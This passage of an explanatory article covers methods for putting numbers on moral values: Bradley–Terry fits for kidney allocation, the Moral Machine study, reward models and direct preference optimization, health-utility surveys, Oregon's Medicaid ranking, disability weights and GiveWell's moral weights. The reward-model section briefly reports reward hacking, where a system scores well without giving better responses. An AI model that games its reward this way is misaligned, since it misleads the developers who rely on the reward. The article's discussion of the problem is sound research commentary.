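| 30, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
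| 70, drinks heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

People penalized heavy drinking more than skin cancer in remission. A second fit, which gave each attribute a single effect, put the patients in the same order. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplied a patient's worth by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. (The published table seems to list these results beside the wrong patients, but they multiply correctly when read in order of the patients' identification numbers.)

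A program that simply maximized total worth would save one patient from the top row rather than four from the second row, whose combined worth is 0.94, or about 360 from the bottom row. Freedman and colleagues say that the scores don't justify this. The large gap between the top two patients shows that people very rarely reject the top one, not that saving that patient is over four times as important.

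Their program therefore uses the worths only to choose among plans that maximize the number of transplants. It always chooses a three-way exchange over a two-way exchange, whoever the patients are.

The researchers tested the program in 20 simulated runs of five years each. The scores affected almost only the pairs that are hardest to match, those with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB. Other pairs received transplants at about the same rate with or without the scores.

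Switching to the evenly spaced weights hardly changed which kinds of patient received a kidney, although it could have. Suppose one plan saves a patient from the top row and one from the bottom, while another saves two patients from the second row. The first plan scores higher under the fitted worths, 1.003 to 0.473, but the second scores higher under the evenly spaced weights, 1.998 to 1.993. Such conflicts were evidently too rare in the simulations to matter. When a tie comes down to choosing one patient or another, only the order of the weights counts, and the comparisons measure order best. The result doesn't show that the heart allocation policy would be similarly unaffected, because that policy depends on the sizes of the weights.

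### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine collected pairwise comparisons on a far larger scale and analyzed them differently. Visitors to the website, which opened in June 2016, chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors could not tell the car to treat both groups equally, and critics later objected to this omission.

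Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas tested each of six differences between the groups: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, higher or lower social status, fit or overweight, and female or male. The thirteenth was entirely random. The site also randomly varied three circumstances in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The six differences and three circumstances made nine dimensions and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

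Awad and colleagues separated the nine effects with conjoint analysis, a way of estimating the influence of several attributes that vary at the same time. They treated each group in a dilemma as one observation, recording its attributes and whether the visitor spared it. To measure the effect of age, they subtracted the share of older groups that people spared from the share of younger groups. Because the site assigned the other circumstances at random, these balance out across millions of dilemmas. Where the site had shown some combinations more often than others, the researchers reweighted the data. The result is called the average marginal component effect:

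effect of youth = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old), averaged over everything else.

The effect of youth was 0.49. Since a younger group always faced an older one in these dilemmas, people spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. Youth was one of the three strongest effects, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. People moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally, and had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The weakest of the nine preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. The effect of staying on course was 0.06, which means people chose it 53% of the time.

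The researchers also used the random dilemmas to compare individual characters with an ordinary adult. People were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than the adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat. They spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method doesn't require a theory of scores and noise. But it measures an average over the dilemmas the site showed. If young groups had sometimes faced other young groups, they would have survived half of those dilemmas whatever people thought about age. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such matched pairs equal representation would halve five of the six effects of character type and strengthen the effects of legality, riding in the car and staying on course. An effect of 0.49 for age therefore can't serve directly as a weight in a car's objective. It also can't show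 whether three quarters of people always spare the young or everyone does so three quarters of the time.

Nearly half a million visitors completed a survey about themselves, and dividing them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. Countries differed more, with a much weaker preference for the young in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and a stronger one in a cluster centered on Latin America. The visitors were volunteers, mostly men and mostly in their twenties and thirties, but adjusting the American data to match the population changed the order or direction of only one effect, the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

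Even a precise measurement of public opinion doesn't settle whether to follow it. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues conclude that governments needn't follow public opinion on this, but should expect to explain themselves and to face a backlash if a car sacrifices children.

### Reward models and direct preference optimization

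Developers of chatbots use the Bradley–Terry formula to train their reward models. If r(x, response) is the score that the model gives a response to prompt x, they minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the likelihood from the kidney example again. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns a maximum into a minimum.

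The way the model produces a score has changed. Freedman and colleagues could estimate a separate number for each of eight patients, but a chatbot can give endless responses. A reward model is therefore usually a large language model adapted to produce a number, which developers read at the end of the response, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes. Developers don't have to list the features in advance, so nobody knows exactly which ones the model relies on.

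During training, each comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(the current gap). This factor is about 0.05 if the chosen response already leads by 3 points and 0.95 if it trails by 3. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, only the gap between rewards matters, not their absolute values. Since people compare responses to the same prompt, adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt would not change the fit. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

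Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula without a separate reward model. Developers normally train a chatbot to earn a high reward while penalizing it for drifting too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible chatbot for this goal gives each response the probability

π(response) = π_start(response) × e^(r/β) / Z,

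where π_start is the starting model's probability and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward that would make a given chatbot optimal:

r = β × ln(π(response) / π_start(response)) + β × ln Z.

Calculating Z would require summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the scores have no natural zero, and Z cancels out because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Developers can then adjust the chatbot's own probabilities to fit people's choices. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or 0.14, so the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 53%, and training continues to widen the gap.

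The Bradley–Terry model remained the standard starting point in 2026. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes the model's loss as part of the standard recipe, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls it the common way to model preferences. Developers use carefully prompted language models as well as people to choose between responses.

The main alternative in recent papers is to score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that an opaque Bradley–Terry reward encourages reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without giving better responses, and that explicit criteria make the evaluation easier to inspect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading AI models grade each response on every criterion, and the researchers train a smaller model to reproduce the median grades. But *A Survey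 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a danger for rubrics too, if a system learns to exploit the particular wording of the criteria. The survey gives the reward as

r = w₁ × (score on criterion 1) + w₂ × (score on criterion 2) + …,

which is the linear formula from the kidney example with criteria in place of years and dependents. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item should weigh.

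## Survey methods that put numbers on moral values

Some decisions, like how to break ties in Freedman and colleagues' kidney program, require only the order of people's preferences. An objective that trades amounts of different outcomes against each other also requires how much more people value one outcome than another. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that help people most per dollar, regularly faces such trades. Its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 could double what 15 very poor people consume for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Nearly everyone would rank preventing one death above doubling one person's consumption for a year, but that ranking doesn't determine where the money should go. If preventing a death is worth 5 doublings, doubling consumption does more good, by 15 to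 10. If it is worth 100, preventing malaria deaths does more good, by 200 to 15.

Scores fitted to pairwise comparisons don't reliably measure how much more people value one thing than another, because the distances between scores reflect how consistently people choose. Most researchers who want to measure this have instead asked people how much they would give up in safety, years of life, help for other patients or money.

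### The expected utility axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gets cardinal numbers from choices between gambles. It applies to any respondent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she finds some gamble between X and Z exactly as good as Y.
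- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, as long as the rest of the gamble stays the same.

In the kidney example, the respondent found giving patient A the kidney exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of B and otherwise C, so A's utility was 3/4. Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. Now take an even chance of A or C. By independence, she can replace A with the gamble she finds equally good without changing the value of the whole. What remains is a chance of B of

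1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

Every gamble among the three patients can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the gamble with the higher chance. This chance equals the gamble's expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Some moral views conflict with the axioms. Someone who thinks that no gain in income could justify even a tiny risk of a death violates continuity. Independence conflicts with a common view about fairness, as the economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967. If two patients have equally strong claims to a kidney, many people think it is better to toss a coin than to pick one of them. Independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as picking.

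Even when the axioms hold, the numbers describe attitudes to gambles. A respondent may think A's outcome is exactly halfway between B's and C's, yet refuse an even gamble because she dislikes taking chances with lives. If she accepts the gamble only when the chance of B is at least 3/4, A's utility is 3/4 instead of 1/2 because of her caution. Treating utilities as amounts of moral value therefore requires a further assumption, as does comparing utilities between people.

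### Five ways to ask

Health economists have the most practice at collecting such numbers. They score a health state, such as living with constant back pain, on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), and call the score a health utility. Multiplying it by the years a person spends in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten years at 0.8 count as eight years in full health.

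The standard gamble turns the theorem into a survey question. As *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* describes it, the respondent compares having a chronic condition for life with a treatment that will either restore perfect health or kill her immediately. What risk of death would she accept to avoid the condition? If she would accept at most 10%, the condition scores

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

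According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, this method was the gold standard for years, although people have trouble with probabilities and systematically violate the assumptions of expected utility theory.

Time trade-off uses no probabilities. Respondents choose between living in a given health state for ten years and then dying, or living in full health for a shorter time, t. Interviewers for *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a rare skin disease, varied t until the respondent found the two lives equally good, then divided t by 10. Someone who settles on eight years gives the state a score of 0.8. The choice of ten years can affect the score. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) found in *The time horizon matters* that people tended to give lower scores when the question covered the rest of their life expectancy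 instead.

In a person trade-off, respondents compare treatments for other people. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, asked respondents to imagine sitting on a panel of experts that had to choose between two treatments. Respondents said how many patients would have to be cured of moderate leg pain to be as good as curing 100 patients of severe shortness of breath. Someone who thinks that 500 cures of a condition are as good as saving 100 lives values one cure at a fifth of a life saved.

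Researchers can also ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research organization IDinsight carried out in 2019 among 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers described a new disease that kills 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine or vaccine that lowers the risk by 5 in 1,000, then asked for the most each person would pay for it. The average answer, adjusted for local prices, was about $393. Because the risk falls by 1 in 200, 200 people paying that amount would together pay about $78,600 to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, which is different from what a person would pay to avoid certain death.

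Rating scales are the simplest method. In *Health utilities and willingness to pay in adult patients with coeliac disease*, patients placed each health state on a line from 0 ("the worst health you can imagine") to 100 ("the best health you can imagine"). They didn't have to trade anything for better health, so their answers don't show whether a move from 40 to 50 matters as much to them as a move from 80 to 90.

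No method has replaced the others. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that time trade-off accounted for 40% of measurements, rating scales for 31% and the standard gamble for 29%.

### One condition, two scores

A respondent could give both of the answers above about the same condition. She would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be rid of it, which scores it at 0.9, and she finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with it, which scores it at 0.8. A health service can either cure 100 people of this condition for ten years, or save 15 people who would each live for ten more years in full health. Saving the 15 is worth 150 healthy years. Curing the 100 is worth

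100 × 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 100 healthy years by the standard gamble, and

100 × 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 200 healthy years by time trade-off.

The health service should save the 15 if it uses the gamble and cure the 100 if it uses time trade-off. A cure is worth 1 minus the score, so it is worth twice as much at 0.8 as at 0.9. Small disagreements between methods therefore matter most for mild conditions, which are also the ones that many people have.

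Both calculations also assume that one can multiply scores by years. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for this in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. A state's score must not depend on how long the state lasts. People must be willing to give up the same fraction of their remaining life for a cure, however long they have left. They must also be indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none. Adding up healthy years across patients requires the further value judgment that a healthy year counts the same whoever gets it.

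### How far the methods disagree

Rating scales tend to give lower scores than gambles. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients scored seven possible results of cancer surgery and their own current health, and the rating scale produced the lower average for all eight. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* reports the same pattern for thyroid surgery and attributes it partly to risk aversion. People who dislike risk accept only a small chance of death, which raises their gamble scores.

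Person trade-offs also differ from the other methods because they can bring in people's views about fairness. If a respondent gives paraplegia a score of 0.8 by time trade-off, she should find saving 125 people with paraplegia as good as saving 100 people without it. But in the studies that Damschroder and colleagues cite, people put nearly equal value on saving a person with paraplegia and saving a person without it. Damschroder and colleagues had 64 people think aloud as they answered both kinds of question. Among the 22 who compared ways of saving lives, 68% brought up a principle other than maximizing healthy years during the person trade-off, such as equal access to treatment or avoiding discrimination. Only 5% did so during the time trade-off. These respondents were answering different questions, since the time trade-off is about how good a life is to live and the person trade-off is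 about whom to save. Such principles came up less often when the choice involved curing people, so they don't explain every gap between the methods.

The IDinsight survey shows how much results can differ between methods even when the same people answer. Interviewers asked respondents what they would pay to lower their own or their child's risk of death. They also had them choose between programs for their community, where one might save 100 children under five and another 500 people over 40. Other questions asked them to weigh saving lives against cash. The table shows the value of one life saved that Redfern and colleagues calculated from each method, in US dollars adjusted for local prices.

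| Person saved | Willingness to pay | Choices between programs |
|---|---|---|
| Child under 5 | $93,029 | $228,755 |
| Child aged 5 to 18 | $76,562 | $180,716 |
| Adult under 40 | $83,715 | $25,163 |
| Adult aged 40 or over | $71,744 | −$162,416 |

A child under five is worth 1.1 times as much as an adult under 40 by one method and 9.1 times as much by the other. Taken literally, the negative weight for older adults would mean that saving them does harm. Redfern and colleagues don't read it that way, since nobody they interviewed argued that saving older people was bad. Many respondents chose the younger group no matter how many older people the other program would save. The statistical model assumed that everyone has the same preferences and that each additional life adds the same amount, and under those assumptions a negative weight fit these choices best.

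People's answers about willingness to pay were inconsistent. Those who first heard about a risk reduction of 5 in 1,000 offered $452 on average, and those who first heard about 10 in 1,000 offered $668. The second group offered only about one and a half times as much for twice the benefit, so the implied value of a life was about $90,500 in the first group and $66,800 in the second.

### Oregon's ranking of treatments

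In 1990, the US state of Oregon tried to use numbers like these to decide which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. It wanted to cover more people by paying for fewer treatments. A state commission ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by their cost per healthy year gained. The health scores used in the ranking came largely from a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated symptoms and disabilities from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

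The physician David Hadorn examined the ranking in 1991. By the commission's figures, capping a tooth cost about $38 and raised the patient's score by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 healthy years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal if untreated, cost about $4,000 and raised the score by 0.71 for 48 years, a gain of 34 healthy years. Both treatments cost just under $120 per healthy year, and tooth caps ranked one place higher. By this arithmetic, capping a little over 100 teeth does as much good as one operation for ectopic pregnancy.

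Hadorn concluded that people feel a duty to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, and that no sum of small benefits outweighs it. Others blamed the ranking on poor data about costs and outcomes. The rating scale may also have skewed the ranking. If people rate minor problems as worse on the scale than their answers to a gamble question would imply, the scale exaggerates the benefit of treating those problems. If the tooth cap's gain had been 0.008 instead of 0.08, each healthy year would have cost about $1,200 and the caps would have ranked far below the surgery.

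The commission gave up the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories instead. It put treatments that prevent death and restore full health near the top, then moved individual treatments by hand where the ranking looked wrong. In 1992 the federal government rejected this version too, because its remaining quality-of-life scores undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. It approved the plan in 1993, after Oregon removed those scores.

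### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life the world loses to each disease and injury, reverses the scale. A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death, so a year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as a fifth of a year lost. For the first large set of weights, ten health experts evaluated 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. They used a person trade-off, but carried it out in full for 22 conditions, according to *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996*. Critics objected that the panel was too small, and some of the weights looked inconsistent.

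For the 2010 study, researchers asked members of the public to make paired comparisons. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* describes surveys of 14,710 people in five countries and another 16,328 online, covering 220 health states. For each question, respondents read about two people in different health states and chose the healthier one. Researchers then fitted a probit regression, closely related to Thurstone's model, to estimate the spacing between conditions from how often respondents disagreed about which was healthier.

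Comparisons of this kind can't show how close a condition is to death in severity, so researchers added a few questions about whether a program that saves lives does more good than one that prevents an illness. These questions are in effect person trade-offs, so the hardest judgment still depends on the older method. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* used the global study's answers for this step because online surveys of the public tend to give poor data on such questions.

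The change also altered what the weights measure. Respondents may well consider a blind person healthy even if they would give up a great deal to avoid going blind. GiveWell (2020) gives the 2008 weight for blindness as 0.6, and the 2010 study put it at about 0.2. Although blindness was no easier to live with, the calculated benefit of curing 100 people of it for ten years therefore fell from 600 healthy years to 200.

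Surveys in single countries don't always reproduce the global weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used the same method with 37,318 people. The Japanese weights correlated highly with the global ones but differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 conditions. In *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018*, respondents in two Indian states ranked conditions similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, but their joint ranking had a correlation of only 0.10 with the global one.

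### Ratings and comparisons in AI feedback

People who judge the output of AI systems can also rate each item or compare two items. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published findings favor comparisons. Ratings take less effort, but people use the numbers differently, and when many items get the top mark, the ratings don't distinguish the best items from the good ones.

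Fageot and colleagues propose collecting both ratings and comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, and estimates that item's score along with the rest. If people can answer only yes or no, ratings and comparisons both follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The model puts all the answers on one scale and gives that scale a neutral point, which comparisons alone can't provide.

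The researchers tested the model on simulated answers about 100 items whose true scores they knew. When a rating and a comparison cost the same and every item mattered equally, the mix of ratings and comparisons made almost no difference. They then looked for a realistic setting in which mixing would help. In that setting, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, errors about the best items counted most, and the program used the ratings to decide which items to compare. With the largest budget, using either format alone gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6 between estimated and true scores, and splitting the budget raised it to over 0.9. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did about as well.

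The result makes sense because ratings, which take less effort than comparisons, can pick out the promising items, and comparisons can put them in order. But an even split of that budget gives 500 ratings per item, and Fageot and colleagues concede that one person can't realistically rate the same item many times independently. The simulated people also behaved as the model assumes, so the test shows that mixing ratings and comparisons can recover scores that already exist, not that real people have such scores for moral questions.

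### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell compares charities using moral weights, the values it assigns to outcomes such as preventing a death. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Until 2019, the weights came mainly from GiveWell's staff, who valued preventing a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85 (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell funded the IDinsight survey to find out what values people like those its charities serve would assign.

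In the questions that compared lives with cash, respondents chose between two programs for their community, one that saved an extra child and one that gave more households a $1,000 transfer. Interviewers varied the number of transfers over three questions. If a respondent chose the extra life every time, the interviewer raised the difference between the programs to 1,000 transfers and then to 10,000. Redfern and colleagues estimate that respondents, on average, valued one child's life the same as 91 transfers, or $91,100, but this average is very imprecise. The estimates were 14.5 transfers for Kenya and 201 for Ghana, with standard errors larger than the estimates.

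About 38% of respondents still chose the extra life over 10,000 transfers, worth $10 million. Many did so on principle, though some doubted that the cash would be well used. In a talk about the survey, Redfern explained that the main estimate uses only the first three answers, which in effect caps how much a refusal can count. Counting the refusals in full would make the value of a life about 50 times higher. Among the 54% who switched to cash, about half switched below 30 transfers, or $30,000. The result therefore depends mostly on how the analyst treats people who rejected the trade.

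GiveWell did not trust the survey to give a coherent picture of people's preferences. It accepted that a value above $10 million might be someone's true view, but found it unhelpful for allocating money and at odds with how governments behave. It still raised its weights for both a child and an adult to 100. In 2020, it adjusted them for age by combining a survey of about 70 large donors (60%), the years of life lost (30%) and one staff member's earlier weights (10%). Preventing the death of a five-year-old now counts for 134, and that of a newborn for 84.

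GiveWell changed its numbers in response to the survey, but used its own judgment to decide by how much. It calls the approach unsatisfactory, partly because the approach grew out of a series of ad hoc projects. If GiveWell doubled the value it assigns to consumption, some programs that raise incomes would pass its bar for funding, and it would probably fund fewer programs that save lives.

Better questions have not solved the problem so far. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports 2025 pilots in which interviewers checked understanding more carefully, warned people about the pitfalls of hypothetical questions and gave them time to think. The answers were no more consistent than in 2019. In Kenya, roughly a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one child's life, similar to the 24% who refused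 the trade-off there in 2019.

### Whether every allocation implies a number

The usual defense of these numbers is that nobody can avoid them. GiveWell argues that anyone who gives to one charity rather than another is implicitly using moral weights, and IDinsight makes the same point about every policymaker with a limited budget. Writing the weights down at least lets other people check them.

Anyone with a limited budget has to choose what to fund, but a choice only sets a limit on the weight given to one outcome relative to another. A donor who spends $10,000 to prevent two deaths, when the money could have doubled 15 people's consumption, must value preventing a death at more than 7.5 doublings, if she is weighing the two at all. Weights of 8, 100 and 10,000 all fit. Further choices at other prices would narrow the range, but only if they are consistent. If she later funds five doublings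 instead of preventing one death for the same price, no single weight fits both decisions.

Some consistent donors have no such weight either. A donor could always fund whatever saves the most lives and consider income only to break ties. This rule violates continuity, and no finite weight reproduces it in every case. It resembles what the 38% said they wanted, but it would be hard to follow fully, because it would rule out spending anything on incomes while money could still lower anyone's risk of death. When people were asked in the same survey about medicine for themselves, they named limited sums. That counts somewhat in GiveWell's favor, though these were poor people talking about their own money, not about what their community ought to do.

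The defense also does not show that surveys produce the right numbers. A weight inferred from a donor's spending applies only to that donor, and may reflect habit or a fixed budget more than a judgment about value.

The argument is strongest for an AI system that maximizes a weighted sum. The weights set a rate of exchange between every pair of benefits, whether or not anyone has thought about it, and any benefit the designer leaves out gets a weight of zero. But designers don't have to use a weighted sum for everything. Freedman and colleagues' program used its scores only to break ties, so nobody had to decide how many older patients one young patient is worth.

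## Choosing the considerations and adding them up

A designer who uses a weighted sum has to choose what goes into it as well as how much each item weighs. The formula for a linear utility is

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where x₁ to x_d are the features of an option, d is the number of features, and each w is a fixed weight. The score for donor lungs, the heart allocation objective and the rubrics for training chatbots all take this form. It assumes that each feature contributes its own amount to the total, whatever the other features are.

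### Why systems use linear utility

The main reason is that people will only answer so many questions. Those who quit the heart transplant study did so after about eight. A designer might prefer to assume only that people's utilities are monotone, meaning that more of a good thing never makes an outcome worse. But Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding the exact best outcome for two people with arbitrary monotone utilities takes a number of bits of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

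Their proof imagines two people who each have a list of acceptable combinations of objectives. Each combination contains exactly half the objectives, and resources are so tight that an outcome can satisfy only one combination. The best outcome pleases both people if their lists overlap and at most one if they don't. To find it, a planner must determine whether the lists overlap. By a standard theorem about communication, this takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible combinations. There are 20 combinations for six objectives, 184,756 for 20 objectives and about 138 billion for 40. Answering a comparison with "this one", "that one" or "equal" supplies at most 1.6 bits.

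Linear utilities take far fewer comparisons to learn. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that needs roughly d log(d/ε) comparisons, where d is the number of objectives and ε is the permitted error in the weights. Doubling the number of objectives slightly more than doubles the number of comparisons. Any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons, so none can do much better.

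The two results cover different tasks, one finding an exact optimum for two people in the worst case and the other approximating one person's weights. With six objectives, as in the heart study, 20 combinations would not be many. The exponential result shows that a designer with many objectives has to assume some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure should be linear. Another advantage of linear utility is that people can read the weights and argue about them.

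### How each answer narrows down the weights

A graph can show the respondent's weights as a point, with the weight of one year of life on the horizontal axis and the weight of one dependent on the vertical axis. If both count in a patient's favor, the point is above and to the right of the origin. Her choice of patient B (10 years, two dependents) over patient A (20 years, none) showed that one dependent weighs more than five years. This rules out every point below a line from the origin that rises five units for each unit across.

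Next, she compares A with someone who would gain four years and has two dependents. The two dependents now have to make up for 16 years. If she chooses A, a dependent weighs less than eight years, which also rules out every point above a line with a slope of 8. Her weights then lie in the narrow wedge between the two lines. A good third question splits the wedge at about 6.5, for example by comparing A with someone who would gain seven years and has two dependents. Asking whether a dependent outweighs three years would be pointless, because every point left in the wedge implies the same answer.

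The wedge extends outward forever, since doubling both weights changes none of her choices. Researchers therefore fix the scale, for instance by making the weights add up to 1. Six weights are too many to draw, but each answer still makes one flat cut through the set of possible weights. The program in the heart study finds the center of the remaining set and constructs two outcomes that would tie under the weights at that center, varying the outcomes in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.

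A single mistaken answer can permanently rule out a respondent's true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues' method can allow for such mistakes by keeping weights that are only slightly inconsistent with an answer. In their simulations of people who made mistakes on close calls, the method ended up with 30% less error than Ge and colleagues' method, though the two had needed about the same number of questions when the answers were perfect.

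Ge and colleagues prove that comparisons collected passively can predict a person's answers to similar comparisons but often don't reveal the weights, even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose every question in a survey sets one dependent against 20 years of life, and a respondent always chooses the years. A dependent could be worth one year to her or 19, and either weight would predict her answers perfectly. But the two weights lead to different choices when a system has to choose between a dependent and ten years. If researchers can choose the questions, they can recover the weights efficiently.

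### What a weighted sum cannot express

Some people care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Suppose a respondent treats having dependents as worth eight years of life. She prefers a patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years to a patient with none who would gain 16. In a linear model, which adds a fixed value for each dependent, that value must therefore be more than six years. She also prefers a patient with one dependent who would gain 12 years to a patient with three who would gain 10, so the value must be less than one year. Her rule is simple and consistent, but no single value per dependent fits both choices.

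Considerations can also interact. Someone may think that dependents matter only if the patient is young, because an older patient's children have probably grown up. In a weighted sum, a dependent adds the same amount to a 30-year-old's score as to a 70-year-old's.

A weighted sum can match every survey answer from a respondent with absolute priorities and still fail on patients outside the survey's range. Suppose a respondent always favors the patient with more years to gain and uses dependents only to break ties. If the survey uses whole years and no patient has more than three dependents, a weight of 4 per year and 1 per dependent reproduces all her choices. But the same weights would favor a patient with five dependents over a patient with none who would gain one more year, and she would choose the second patient.

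Philosophers have criticized adding on more general grounds. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani and colleagues cite Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy". Kagan argues that an act's moral status isn't always the sum of separate contributions, and that how much one factor matters can depend on which others are present.

A designer can fix any one of these problems by adding a feature. "Has any dependents" can replace the number of dependents, and "young and has dependents" can be a separate feature. The formula is still a weighted sum, but of different features. However, six features have 15 possible pairs, each feature could have a threshold anywhere in its range, and every addition requires asking people more questions. So it helps to know which thresholds and interactions people use.

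### How people say they decide

For their 2025 study, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans, who imagined serving on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants named the features they thought relevant, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. The interviewers built the first pair around two features that the participant had called relevant. They took the other two pairs from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that people often changed their answers to those pairs. Of the 20 participants, 14 gave the kidney to Patient A in one of these pairs and 12 did in the other.

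Ten participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other nonlinear way. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Four thought that time on the waiting list mattered mainly once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two wanted age to count only against patients who were much older than the others.

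Participants also described shortcuts. Seven ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, and decided based on the remaining ones. In hard cases, eight relied on one prominent feature, but not always the same one. Given the same pair, one participant went by years of life gained and another by time waiting. Four gave the patients points. One of these gave three points to a patient ahead on dependents, years of life and weight, and two to a patient ahead on working hours and waiting time, then added that dependents and years of life counted for more.

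Some participants also said that the importance of one consideration depended on another. Two said that child dependents matter only when the children or the patient is young. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Another thought ten extra years were especially valuable to a parent, because a child could reach adulthood in that time.

The interviewers described five strategies, including following a gut feeling and using if-then rules, and many participants still said that assigning weights and adding them was closest to what they did. They could say which features weighed more but could not give precise weights. With only 20 interviews, the counts are weak evidence of how common each habit is. Participants may also have made up some of their reasons afterward, a few changed their minds as they talked, and many confused how they had decided with the policy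 they would recommend.

It is also unclear which of these habits a system should copy. The participant who counted dependents as yes or no gave a moral reason, and a system that ignored it would misrepresent that person's view. Someone who drops a two-year difference in waiting time may think it morally trivial, or may find five features too many to keep in mind. A computer doesn't need to save effort, so in the second case copying the shortcut would build a human limitation into the system for no benefit. Keswani and colleagues want models to capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. Researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone, so they have to ask people for their reasons.

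### A model that edits features before adding them

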